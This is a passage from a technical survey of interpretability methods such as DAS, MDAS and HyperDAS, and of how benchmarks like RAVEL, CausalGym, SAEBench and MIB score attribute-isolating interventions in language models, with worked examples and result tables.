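Lower scores are better. DAS scored 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for patching whole heads. The results don't include a do-nothing baseline, so it is hard to tell whether 2.08 is good. On a pair where only the identity signal should flip, a patch that did nothing would miss the prediction by about 1.5, for a squared distance of 2.4. The published scores are not directly comparable with that figure because they average over several kinds of pair and include the variation between sentences.

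In the invented pair, the natural target is the source run's +4. The scores for the three patches, and for two others as reference points, are then:

| Log odds after the patch | Accuracy | Log odds ratio | Recovery | FLDD | Squared distance from +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 64 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 44% | 88% | 20.25 |
| +1 | 1 | 5 | 63% | 125% | 9 |
| +4 (same as source) | 1 | 8 | 100% | 200% | 0 |
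| +12 | 1 | 16 | 200% | 400% | 64 |

The +12 patch ranks first by log odds ratio, recovery or FLDD. By squared distance it scores no better than doing nothing, because squared distance doesn't record the direction of a miss. A patch with twice the effect it should have therefore gets the same score as one with no effect.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A method may also produce a large shift because it is good at moving outputs in general. Arora and colleagues designed CausalGym partly to test for this. They built 28 of its 29 tasks from SyntaxGym, a collection of English grammar tests, and added one of their own. SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, so they turned the items into templates and recombined the parts to make more. Each example pairs two grammatical sentences that differ in one feature. For instance, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with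 "any", but if "The" replaces "No", the sentence needs "some".

The models are nine sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. For each task, the researchers used 400 examples to find a direction and 100 others to test it. They repeated this at every layer $\ell$ and every region $r$ of the template (such as the subject or the verb), patching the region's last token. A method's overall score takes the best region in each of the $L$ layers and averages over layers:

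$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\,\max_{r}\;\overline{\text{log odds ratio}}\,(\ell, r)$$

The score uses the maximum over regions because information about the feature must be somewhere in every layer but can move between tokens from one layer to the next. Choosing the best region on the same examples used to compute the score can inflate the score by chance. But random directions scored at most 0.05 under the same procedure, so chance alone does not produce scores like those of DAS.

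The control tasks, which use "dog" and "give" as answers, measure how much of a score comes from the method's flexibility. They are adapted from John Hewitt and Percy Liang's earlier work on probes. In the gender task, for instance, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she", while the sentences and their division into two classes stay the same. Selectivity is the real score minus the control score. The researchers calculate it at each layer and region, then combine the results as above. If DAS can raise "she" relative to "he" by 10 at one location and, after retraining on the control task, "give" relative to "dog" by 7, its selectivity there is 3.

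Only DAS gets this second chance, because renaming the answers does not change the directions that the other methods find.

The scores for four of the models, averaged over all tasks, were:

| Pythia model | Log odds ratio: DAS | Log odds ratio: probe | Selectivity: DAS | Selectivity: probe | Selectivity: difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
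| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 2.8B | 8.88 | 3.72 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 |

DAS had the highest log odds ratio in all nine models. It had the highest selectivity only in the three smallest, and in the third of these it beat the probe by just 0.01. From 1.4 billion parameters up, even the difference of means was more selective. In the 1B model, less than a third of the DAS score survived the subtraction. (Tanyel and Ayvaz have since re-examined the ranking, using whole-state patching as the reference.)

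The probe's selectivity in the 1B model is 4.24, higher than its starting score of 3.66. This is possible only if some of its control scores were negative, meaning that the patch moved "dog" and "give" in the wrong direction. Such movement raises selectivity without showing whether the direction carries grammatical gender. The probe's lead over DAS is therefore somewhat less informative than the sharp drop in the DAS score.

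A control can also use real words. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) trained DAS on sentences such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him". They then tested the learned directions on other constructions with the same kind of gap, dividing each score by the score on the training constructions. Because a direction might succeed just by making a full stop more likely, one control kept the same two continuations but contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that don't. This control, and another on subject–verb agreement, showed significantly less transfer than the constructions with gaps.

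### Which pairs are in the test set

The choice of test pairs can change a score as much as the choice of formula. If the source has the same value of the attribute as the base, a correct patch leaves the answer alone, and so does a patch that has learned nothing. Let $q$ be the share of pairs on which the attribute changes, $S$ the accuracy on those pairs and $I$ the accuracy on the rest. The overall accuracy is

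$$A = qS + (1 - q)I$$

A patch that does nothing has $S = 0$ and $I = 1$. If the attribute should change in only 10% of the pairs, this patch scores 90%. A patch that always transfers the attribute but disturbs the answer in a fifth of the other pairs scores 82%, so the patch that does nothing ranks higher.

Chang and colleagues test each variable on two separate sets of pairs. In the sensitivity set, the source changes the variable, and in the invariance set, it does not. On the hierarchical equality task, with 1,000 pairs per set, DAS scored 99.4% for sensitivity and nearly 100% for invariance on the variable for the left pair's equality. A patch that did nothing would have scored 0% for sensitivity and 100% for invariance. For cities, Huang and colleagues similarly use separate Cause and Iso scores, which they average to get the Disentangle score.

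Separating the two scores helps only if a study reports both. For 4-bit binary addition, Chang and colleagues report their equally weighted average. The lowest average, 76.7% for one version of their own method, could come from carry digits that failed to transfer or from answers that changed when they shouldn't have. Their multiple-choice test uses only pairs in which the variable changes, so it does not measure invariance.

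Even a high sensitivity score can be misleading if the source differs from the base in a way that gives the patch a shortcut. Mueller and colleagues encountered this problem when looking for the digit that Llama-3.1 carries in two-digit addition. For example, the base 17 + 75 = 92 has a carry and the source 11 + 71 = 82 does not, so removing the carry from the base should give 82. But a patch that copies the tens digit of the source's answer also gives 82. On pairs chosen to change the carry, DAS appeared to find the carry in the middle layers, but Mueller and colleagues think it had probably found the tens digit of the answer. Random pairs can distinguish the two. With 17 + 25 = 42 as the base and 30 + 47 = 77 as the source, removing the carry should give 32, whereas copying the tens digit gives 72. On random pairs, the patches failed completely.

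## Moving one attribute and leaving the others alone

The Paris and Tokyo example comes from RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models). Huang and colleagues built this benchmark to measure whether a patch changes the target attribute to the source's value and whether the other attributes keep the base's values.

### Entities, prompts and splits

RAVEL covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type:

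| Type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | biological category, color, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty, industry, work location, gender bias | 799 | 50 |

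An attribute prompt names an entity and leads up to one attribute, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some begin with a few solved examples, and others are fragments of structured data with a blank field. An entity prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", is a sentence from Wikipedia that names the entity but doesn't lead up to any of its attributes. The base is always an attribute prompt, because there has to be an answer to check, but the source can be either kind. When the source is an entity prompt, the model isn't about to output "Asia", so a patch can't succeed by copying a finished answer.

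If the model gets a fact wrong without a patch, a wrong answer after the patch is uninformative. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the entities and templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate. For cities, this left 800 entities and 90 templates, and the model answered 97% of the prompts correctly. For the other four entity types, it answered 94% to 96% correctly. A latitude or longitude counted as correct if it was within 2 degrees of the true value.

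They divided the data into training, development and test sets in two ways. The Entity split divides the entities and uses the same templates throughout, so a subspace trained on some cities has to work on others. The Context split divides the templates and keeps the same entities, so the subspace has to work for familiar cities in new wordings. Linear probes show how much this matters. On the Context split, probes on layer 7 were almost perfect for every attribute, since they had seen every entity in training. On the Entity split, they got 18% of latitudes right and none of the past tenses. (No classifier could have done better on past tenses, because each verb has its own and the classifier had never seen the right label.)

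### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Let $A$ be the target attribute and $\mathcal{A}$ the full set of attributes for that type of entity. Write $A_b$ and $A_s$ for its values in the base and source, and $\hat{y}$ for the patched model's answer. Cause is the share of prompts about $A$ on which the answer becomes the source's:

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \text{mean}\;\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y} = A_s\right]$$

Iso, short for isolation, applies the same patch to prompts about each other attribute $B$ and measures how often the base's answer survives:

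$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1}\sum_{B \neq A}\text{mean}\;\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y} = B_b\right]$$

Disentangle is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\right]$$

Suppose someone patches the continent from Tokyo into Paris, and cities have only three attributes. These are some possible outcomes:

| Effect of the patch | Continent prompt | Country prompt | Language prompt | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
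|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Europe | France | French | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| The whole city changes | Asia | Japan | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| The language changes too | Asia | France | Japanese | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Only the continent changes | Asia | France | French | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The state is damaged | Africa | Brazil | French | 0 | 0.5 | 25% |

The first two rows have the same score, and this is not a coincidence. Let $s = 1 - \text{Iso}$ be the share of answers about other attributes that the patch spoils. Then

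$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Cause} - s\right)$$

A score of 50% therefore means that the target attribute changes as intended as often as the other attributes change when they shouldn't. For example, a patch that transfers all of a city's attributes in 30% of runs and does nothing in the rest scores 50%. Only the part of the score above 50% reflects selectivity. Doubling that part gives the gap between the rates of intended and unintended changes, so a score of 60% means a gap of 20 percentage points.

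In practice, the floor on Llama2-7B is slightly lower. Without a patch, the model gets about 95% of the filtered prompts right, averaged over the five types, so a patch that changes nothing would have an Iso score of about 95% and a Disentangle score of about 48%. This assumes that base and source always have different values of the target attribute. If they sometimes share a value, the same patch would also score above zero on Cause.

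The score without any intervention varies by task. In the task about Mary and John, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports that doing nothing gives an interchange accuracy of 33.3% on the position signal and 100% on the identity signal. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) extends RAVEL's three scores from facts about entities to axioms in ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how categories relate. It first averages within each prompt template, so that templates with many examples don't dominate.

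### Training against side effects

In MDAS, Huang and colleagues' multi-task version of DAS, the loss has an extra term for each attribute that should stay the same:

$$L = L_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1}\sum_{B \neq A} L_{\text{Iso}}(B)$$

All the terms are cross-entropy losses on the patched model's output, and they differ only in the prompt and the target answer. For example, when the language subspace is patched from Tokyo into prompts about Paris, the target for "People in Paris speak" is "Japanese", and the target for "Paris is in the continent of" is still "Europe". A direction that helps produce "Japanese" but also changes "Europe" to "Asia" lowers one term and raises another, so gradient descent moves toward directions without that side effect. The same extra terms can train a mask over neurons.

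Huang and colleagues compared these methods with sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to break activations into interpretable parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a state into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs the state from them. Most latents are zero for any given input. Their autoencoder converted the 4,096 numbers in Llama2-7B's state into 16,384 latents. Its training doesn't use the attributes, so they fitted a classifier afterwards to choose which latents to patch. An autoencoder, unlike a rotation, loses some of the state in reconstruction, which alone can change the model's answers.

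The table gives Disentangle scores averaged over the five types of entity. They patched cities at layer 16 and everything else at layer 7.

| Method | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7% | 53.9% |
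| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Half of these methods score about as well as doing nothing, or worse. Whole-state patching would score 50% if it cleanly replaced one entity with another, so its 40.5% means that many patched answers match neither the old entity nor the new one. MDAS scores best on both splits, but its 60.1% on new entities means that intended changes occur only about 20 percentage points more often than unintended ones. For DAS, the difference is 13 points.

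The averages also hide large differences between types. On new cities, DAS had a Cause of 73% and an Iso of 51%, while MDAS had 57% and 90%. The extra loss cut the share of spoiled answers from 49% to 10% but lowered Cause by 16 points, and MDAS's Disentangle score was 73.4%. On new verbs, training produced a patch that does very little, and MDAS's Disentangle score was 49.5%, from a Cause of 8.8% and an Iso of 90.2%.

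DAS got a similar score for the past tense of verbs with the opposite pattern, a Cause of 92.0% and an Iso of 11.9%, so the patch replaced nearly everything about the verb. This may be because each of the four attributes identifies the verb uniquely. If the model stores the verb's identity and computes its forms later, there may be no separate past tense to patch.

### How the rank and the layer affect isolation

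The rank of the subspace also affects the tradeoff between Cause and Iso. Huang and colleagues varied the share of dimensions they patched from about 1% to about 50%. As the share grew, Cause generally rose and Iso fell. A larger subspace can capture more of the target attribute, but it also captures more of the other attributes.

MDAS reached high Disentangle scores with about 4% of the dimensions, but for most attributes, DAS and MDAS scored higher at larger ranks, such as 512 or 2,048. A subspace of rank 2,048 covers half the state's dimensions, so a good score at that size is weak evidence that the attribute has a small subspace of its own.

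Huang and colleagues also trained an MDAS subspace for a city's country at each layer. Cause on new cities was low in the early layers and fairly high from layer 8 on. Iso rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16, and Disentangle peaked at layer 16. They take this as a sign that the model gradually separates the attributes as it processes the text.

Timing could account for part of the rise. When the patch is at a later layer, information from the unpatched state has had more layers in which to reach the tokens after the city's name. If the continent has already reached a later token, a patch at the city's name won't change it there, even if country and continent are still mixed together at the city's name. But the country would reach later tokens too, which should lower Cause, and Cause was still fairly high.

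### Attributes that resist separation

With plain DAS, patching any attribute of a city tended to change its continent and time zone too. A continent patch, for example, changed the time zone 62% of the time. These two attributes are linked because most time zones in the data begin with the name of a continent or something close to it, as in "Asia/Shanghai". MDAS removed most of these side effects and could separate language from continent, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods (the adversarial probe, both kinds of mask, DAS and MDAS) had difficulty separating those last two pairs.

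Such a failure barely lowers the overall scores. A city has five attributes besides the target, so if a country patch always changed the language and nothing else, Iso would still be 80%. With perfect Cause, Disentangle would be 90%. The MDAS results on the Context split show the difficulty more clearly. MDAS protected the other attributes better, raising Iso for the language subspace from 28% to 90%, but Cause fell from 54% to 20%.

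One possible explanation is that the attributes are logically tied. If the later layers compute the continent from the country, a patched model that puts Paris in both Japan and Asia is consistent, and RAVEL's scoring rule wrongly counts "Asia" as an error. Huang and colleagues mention such ripple effects for the pairs that MDAS could not separate.

However, whether one attribute logically determines another is a poor guide to how hard the two are to separate. Latitude doesn't determine longitude, and Huang and colleagues describe the two as less correlated than country is with continent or time zone. A country determines the continent in nearly every case, yet Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) separated the two in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They used 40 cities with one-token names and trained DAS to change the country without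 the continent, or the reverse. DAS reached a Disentangle score of about 95% throughout the first seven layers. At layer 1, the country subspace changed the country in 94% of test pairs and left the continent alone in 93%. A mask over neurons scored only about 70%.

So at least in GPT-2 Small, a patch can produce a city whose country and continent contradict each other. The test was easier than either of RAVEL's splits, because the researchers divided pairs of cities at random between training and testing, and the same 40 cities appeared in both. A subspace might have worked by relying on peculiarities of those cities.

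It is also possible that the methods are at fault. The five methods have different training objectives, which makes a quirk of one objective an unlikely cause. But they share other limits. All of them patch one layer at the last token of the name, and all of them copy either neurons or a linear subspace. An attribute that is spread over several tokens would escape them all. (HyperDAS, which learns the token position, relaxes one of these limits.)

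Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined one such failure in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained MDAS to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, and its interchange accuracy on held-out examples was only 14.3%. To find out where it worked, they linked two inputs whenever patches in both directions gave the right answers. About 10% of the possible links were present. The densely linked groups consisted almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Accuracy was around 98% within these groups and very low among the remaining cities. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated the language only by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters.

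An even simpler explanation may be that MDAS met the isolation requirement by hardly changing the language at all, much as it did with verbs on Llama2-7B. Between two English-speaking cities, a correct language patch changes nothing, so it gives the same result as an ineffective one. An ineffective patch would therefore also produce dense groups of cities that share a language, and the largest groups would belong to the most common languages.

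Finally, the model itself may not store the two attributes separately. It might store a city's country and derive the language from that when the prompt requires it. For coordinates, it might store a location, or just the city's identity, and compute both numbers later. The weak probe results for latitude (18%) and longitude (13%) on new cities are consistent with this, though they come from layer 7 and the patches from layer 16.

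A single method that separates two attributes on new entities and in new contexts would show that separate subspaces exist. Repeated failures cannot show that they don't, because a better method might succeed. For country and language, the agreement between methods is evidence that the result reflects the model, but nobody has ruled out a limitation that the methods share.

### RAVEL as a test of sparse autoencoders

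Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made RAVEL one of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder gives each attribute its own latents, swapping the right latents should change one attribute and leave the rest alone. Their version of the test works as follows:

1. Choose the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the language model is most accurate. The entities are cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender).
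2. Run the autoencoder on the state at the last token of the name, once for the base and once for the source.
3. Train a mask that chooses which latents to copy from the source. Half of the 7,000 training examples reward Cause and half reward Iso.
4. Convert the mixed latents back into a state, put it into the base run, and score the answers on 3,000 other examples.

Huang and colleagues chose latents with a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues instead used a trained mask, taken from Chaudhary and Geiger, which is more favorable to autoencoders because it selects latents by their effect on the output. The mask didn't help much in Chaudhary and Geiger's own experiment. The best of four public autoencoders for GPT-2 Small only matched the mask over neurons, at about 70%, and the other three did worse. One reason was poor reconstruction. At layer 1, passing the state through one of the autoencoders,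 with no patch, cut GPT-2's accuracy on the cities from 100% to about 50%.

SAEBench covers more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, and its main comparisons use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. To set an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained MDAS and a mask together directly on the model's states, and this combination scored 0.87. That score is far above MDAS's 60.1% and 65.6% on Llama2-7B, but the SAEBench test leaves out verbs and the laureates' award and birth years, for which MDAS averaged below 50% on new entities.

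Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and specific latents in a nested hierarchy, did best on this test, and the original ReLU design did worst. These rankings apply to autoencoders with 40 to 200 latents active at a time, roughly the range in which people find latents easiest to interpret. But scores tended to be higher when more than 400 were active. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because an autoencoder with few active latents has to pack several concepts into each one. *AdaptiveK* (2025) likewise reports that some designs reach high RAVEL scores only with over 1,000 latents active, far too many for a person to read through.

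Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on one published autoencoder for the same layer to check how stable the scores are. Disentangle averaged 0.706, from a Cause of 0.676 and an Iso of 0.736. The gap between intended and unintended changes was therefore 41 points, compared with 74 for the reference method. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a similar score, 0.717, for autoencoders trained on less data. In Chanin's runs, Disentangle had a standard deviation of 0.001, while Cause and Iso each varied by nearly 0.02. This is probably because the mask settles at a slightly different balance each time, so a gain in one score offsets a loss in the other. A difference of 0.01 between two autoencoders is therefore meaningful for Disentangle but not for Cause.

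The test does at least detect a broken autoencoder. When Chanin also shuffled the directions an autoencoder uses to rebuild the state, its score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and with random weights it scored 0.291. Both scores are well below the 0.5 that a patch that does nothing would get, presumably because a bad reconstruction spoils answers that the patch was supposed to leave alone.

The RAVEL score is less good at detecting whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted one part of each autoencoder and trained the rest as usual. In some, the directions for rebuilding the state stayed at or near random values, and in others, the weights that determine when each latent is active stayed random. Reconstruction remained reasonably good, unlike in Chanin's broken versions. These autoencoders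 scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. With more than 70,000 latents available, training a mask can apparently produce a fairly selective patch from mostly random directions. A good score therefore shows that some combination of latents can move an attribute, even if no individual latent represents it.

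## Finding the layer, the tokens and the features to patch

DAS learns a subspace at a site that researchers have already chosen, such as the last token of a city's name at layer 16. If the model stores an attribute elsewhere, even the best subspace at that site won't transfer it. Researchers can't tell from a low score alone whether they picked the wrong site or the model has no separate variable for the attribute.

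### Trying every site

The simplest way to choose a site is to train at every combination of layer and token position and compare the results. This takes one run per combination, and more if the rank is also unknown. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* covered every layer at two or three token positions, which took 52 to 96 runs per variable in each model and 1,188 in total. Chang and colleagues needed eight and a half hours to run DAS for two variables in Gemma-2-2B, although they searched only the last token of the prompt.

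Many researchers save time by choosing the token to patch in advance. They assume that a model collects information about an entity at the last token of its name. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *HyperDAS* that this doesn't hold for every entity, so their method chooses the tokens separately for each pair of prompts.

### How HyperDAS chooses tokens and a subspace

HyperDAS trains a second transformer to set the patch for Llama3-8B. This second transformer is called a hypernetwork because its output sets part of another network's computation. For example, a researcher might want to transfer the country from the source prompt "I love Paris" to the base prompt "Vienna is in".

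1. Encode a description. The hypernetwork takes the words "the country of a city" as input. Its attention also has access to Llama's activations on both prompts, at every layer. The result is a single vector $e$ that represents what to look for.
2. Pair the tokens. For each base token $i$ and source token $j$, the method combines the two states and scores the combination against $e$. Each base token also gets a score for being left alone. The scores become weights $g$ that add up to one for each base token, and they define a mixed state:

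$$\tilde{h}_i = g_{i0}\,h_{b,i} + \sum_j g_{ij}\,h_{s,j}$$

3. Turn the subspace. All attributes share one set of 128 orthonormal directions. A small network converts $e$ into a vector $v$, and a Householder transformation reflects the directions using $v$:

$$H = I - 2\,\frac{vv^\top}{v^\top v}$$

4. Patch. The method applies the usual subspace patch at each base token, with the mixed state in place of the source state.

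If the transfer works, "nna", the last token of "Vienna", gets nearly all its weight from "Paris", the other base tokens stay unchanged, and the model answers "France".

A Householder transformation reverses the part of a vector that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. This reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the directions remain orthonormal. For example, if the shared direction is (1, 0) and $v$ is (1, −2), then $H$ has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and the new direction is (0.6, 0.8).

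One reflection changes a large subspace very little. It does not move any direction in the shared subspace that is perpendicular to $v$, and a subspace of rank 128 has at least 127 independent such directions. The subspaces for country and language therefore share at least 126 dimensions. If both patches use the same tokens, any difference between their effects must come from the remaining one or two dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors $v$ form a cluster for each attribute of a city, but that latitude and longitude have very similar vectors. These two are also among the attributes that earlier methods failed to separate.

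The mixed states let gradient descent adjust the pairing gradually. For the final test, the method keeps a pair only if it has the highest weight of any pair containing either token. To prepare for this, a penalty in the second half of training discourages the hypernetwork from copying one source token into several base tokens. The trained method still patches more than one token 53% of the time.

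HyperDAS doesn't choose the layer, so Sun and colleagues trained it separately at different layers. For cities, it did best around layer 15 of 32, where it mostly patched the tokens of the city's name. At layer 29, in prompts formatted as data, it often patched punctuation tokens, which were not previously known to store attributes.

### Results and cost

Sun and colleagues compared HyperDAS with MDAS, the version of DAS that also trains on the attributes that should stay the same. MDAS always patched the last token of the name. The table gives Disentangle scores on Llama3-8B for two versions of HyperDAS, symmetric and asymmetric. Only the symmetric version has to use the same rule for picking tokens in the base and the source.

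| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS, asymmetric | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 66.9% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Nobel laureate | 74.8% | 75.3% | 73.8% |
| Occupation | 69.4% | 74.8% | 68.1% |
| Physical object | 91.5% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Verb | 77.0% | 96.0% | 62.6% |
| Average | 76.0% | 84.7% | 76.9% |

These scores are for new prompts about familiar entities, since all of RAVEL's cities appear in the training data. They are not comparable with the earlier Llama2-7B results, partly because the verbs here have two attributes instead of four.

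Both versions gain a lot on cities, but they differ by 33 points on verbs. Sun and colleagues also trained a single hypernetwork for all five types. The asymmetric version averaged 80.7% and the symmetric version 54.8%. The symmetric version barely changed anything, since its average combines a Cause score of about 12% with an Iso score of about 98%.

HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS for one pass through the training data for a city's country. It therefore saves computation when the alternative is running MDAS at three or more token positions. It also needs less memory when there are many attributes. For all 23 attributes in the benchmark, Sun and colleagues put the total at 68 gigabytes for HyperDAS and 110 for MDAS, which stores a separate subspace for each attribute.

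### Finding an attribute or inserting it

A hypernetwork is powerful enough that it might get the right answers by adding information to the model instead of finding what is already there. Sun and colleagues raise this concern and describe three safeguards.

The first is a mask over the base prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of" and the description specifies latitude. The patch should leave the answer, "Austria", unchanged. A hypernetwork with access to the whole prompt can detect that the question is about the country and not patch at all. It would then get a perfect Iso score without separating latitude from any other attribute. Sun and colleagues observed this shortcut in training, so they now mask every token from the mention of the attribute onward.

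Words before that point could still reveal the question, as "People in" does in "People in Paris speak". But another of their experiments suggests that this leak is small. When they replaced the subspace patch with a whole-state patch, Cause for cities fell from 70.8% to 0.8%, and Iso was 97.4%. A hypernetwork that could detect the question could have scored high on both by replacing the whole city only when the question was about the target attribute, but this one learned to do almost nothing.

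The second safeguard is the one-to-one pairing of tokens. Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS on occupations with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a very strong one. With mixed states, all three versions had a Disentangle score of about 94%. But without the penalty, the method copied the last token of the source entity into most of the base prompt. With the very strong penalty, it blended many states together, which Sun and colleagues compare to steering the model. Both of these versions did badly under one-to-one pairing, so a high score with mixed states did not show that a patch was sensible.

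Symmetry is the third safeguard. If one place in the state holds the country, researchers should be able to both copy the country from that place and write it there. Sun and colleagues encourage this by randomly swapping the order in which the method combines base and source states. With this change, the method used the last token of the name in both prompts.

For three-token names, however, the asymmetric version copied from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but wrote into the second-to-last token of the base name. In an ordinary run, the state at that token can't depend on the last piece of the name, because tokens can't attend to later ones. The model therefore can't be storing a country there that it worked out from the full name. A successful patch at that token shows that later computation will use a country placed there, but it doesn't show that the model normally places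 one there.

The 84.7% average comes from this asymmetric version. With all three safeguards, HyperDAS leads MDAS by less than one point on average, although the gap on cities is still 17 points.

Despite the safeguards, the hypernetwork could also insert information. It has access to the source run, so it could in principle detect that the source city is in France and choose a direction that makes "France" more likely. Removing its attention to Llama's activations largely prevents this, although the pairing of tokens still depends on those activations. With that attention removed, Cause for cities fell only from 70.8% to 68.2%, so inserted answers probably account for little of the success there. Iso fell by 10 points, so some of the separation came from adjusting the patch to individual prompts. Even this restricted version scored 76.1%, well above MDAS. For cities, HyperDAS therefore seems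 to find something that MDAS misses. However, none of these checks is a control task like those in CausalGym.

### Comparing features on the MIB benchmark

Even at the right token, researchers have to decide what to copy. They can choose neurons, principal components, the latents of a sparse autoencoder or the rotated dimensions of DAS. The causal-variable track of MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares these options. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), an entry consists of a featurizer that converts a state into features, an inverse that converts them back, and a list of the features that are supposed to hold the variable. An entry can also include a program that picks the tokens to patch.

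The evaluators copy the listed features from the source run and calculate interchange accuracy. At each layer they use the best of a few token positions, then report both the mean over layers and the best layer. The tasks include RAVEL's cities, two-digit addition, and multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" For multiple choice, the variables are the position of the correct option and the letter that labels it.

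The table gives mean accuracies on Llama-3.1. Three of the methods learn a mask to select which features to copy. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* added the random subspaces, which have the same rank as the DAS subspaces.

| Variable | Whole state | Random subspace | Mask over PCA components | Mask over autoencoder latents | Mask over neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 53% | 62% | 62% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
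| Country | 47% | 51% | 48% | 50% | 53% | 58% |
| Language | 47% | 56% | 53% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| Position of the right option | 46% | 33% | 53% | 58% | 66% | 77% |
| Letter of the right option | 77% | 16% | 65% | 80% | 86% | 94% |
| Carried digit | 35% | 26% | 37% | 38% | 47% | 54% |

DAS has the highest mean for every variable, and masks over raw neurons do better than masks over autoencoder latents. The published city scores look much weaker when compared with those of random subspaces, because even a patch that does nothing gets at least half the pairs right. The autoencoder scores 50% for country, which is no better than a random subspace, and 64% for continent, which is only two points better. DAS beats the random subspace by 13 points for continent and by 7 for the other two city variables. The autoencoder does much better on multiple choice, where random subspaces score low.

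For some variables, the score at the best layer is less informative than the mean score across layers. Whole-state patches score 100% for the letter at their best layer, because near the end of the network the last token's state is practically the answer. But the mean is also biased, because it rewards a method for producing the right output at every layer, including layers where the model may not have computed the variable yet.

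### Non-linear featurizers

For the 2025 shared task, Arad and colleagues invited researchers to improve on these baselines. One team entered the causal-variable track with two extensions of DAS. The larger passes the features through a small neural network while the subspace is training. The simpler keeps only a tanh function, which squeezes each number to between −1 and 1.

On Llama-3.1, the simpler method scored 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language. The larger method had the same scores except for 83% on continent. Both beat DAS by 8 to 12 points on these attributes. The gains were smaller for the position of the right option, where the larger method scored 81% against DAS's 77% on Llama-3.1 and 81% against 78% on Qwen-2.5. For the carried digit, the simpler method scored 53%, one point below DAS.

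Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes that these methods isolate variables in the model, since a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can match almost any variable. This is less of a worry here because the team used the small network only during training, so it can't compute the answer in the scored runs. Adding the network to the tanh function also didn't improve the city scores, which suggests that its extra flexibility didn't produce the gain. The training procedure may still have found directions that change the output but aren't the ones the model uses.

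### Narrowing the search with optimal transport

PLOT, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2026, reduces the number of sites where DAS has to train. It first swaps each variable in the high-level causal model and records how the answers change over many pairs. It then patches the whole state at each layer of the language model and records how the output probabilities change. If a layer carries a variable, its record should be similar to that variable's record.

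Optimal transport then matches variables to layers by minimizing the total weighted squared distance between their records. This produces a table of weights showing how strongly each variable matches each layer. Chang and colleagues use a variant in which irrelevant layers can remain mostly unmatched. On a separate set of pairs, they patch the layers with the largest weights, keep the best one, and train DAS only there. PLOT can also skip DAS and repeat the matching within the chosen layer, using blocks of neurons or principal components.

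They tested this on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, again at the last token only. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

| Method | Position of the right option | Letter of the right option | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 |
| DAS at the layer PLOT chose | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 |
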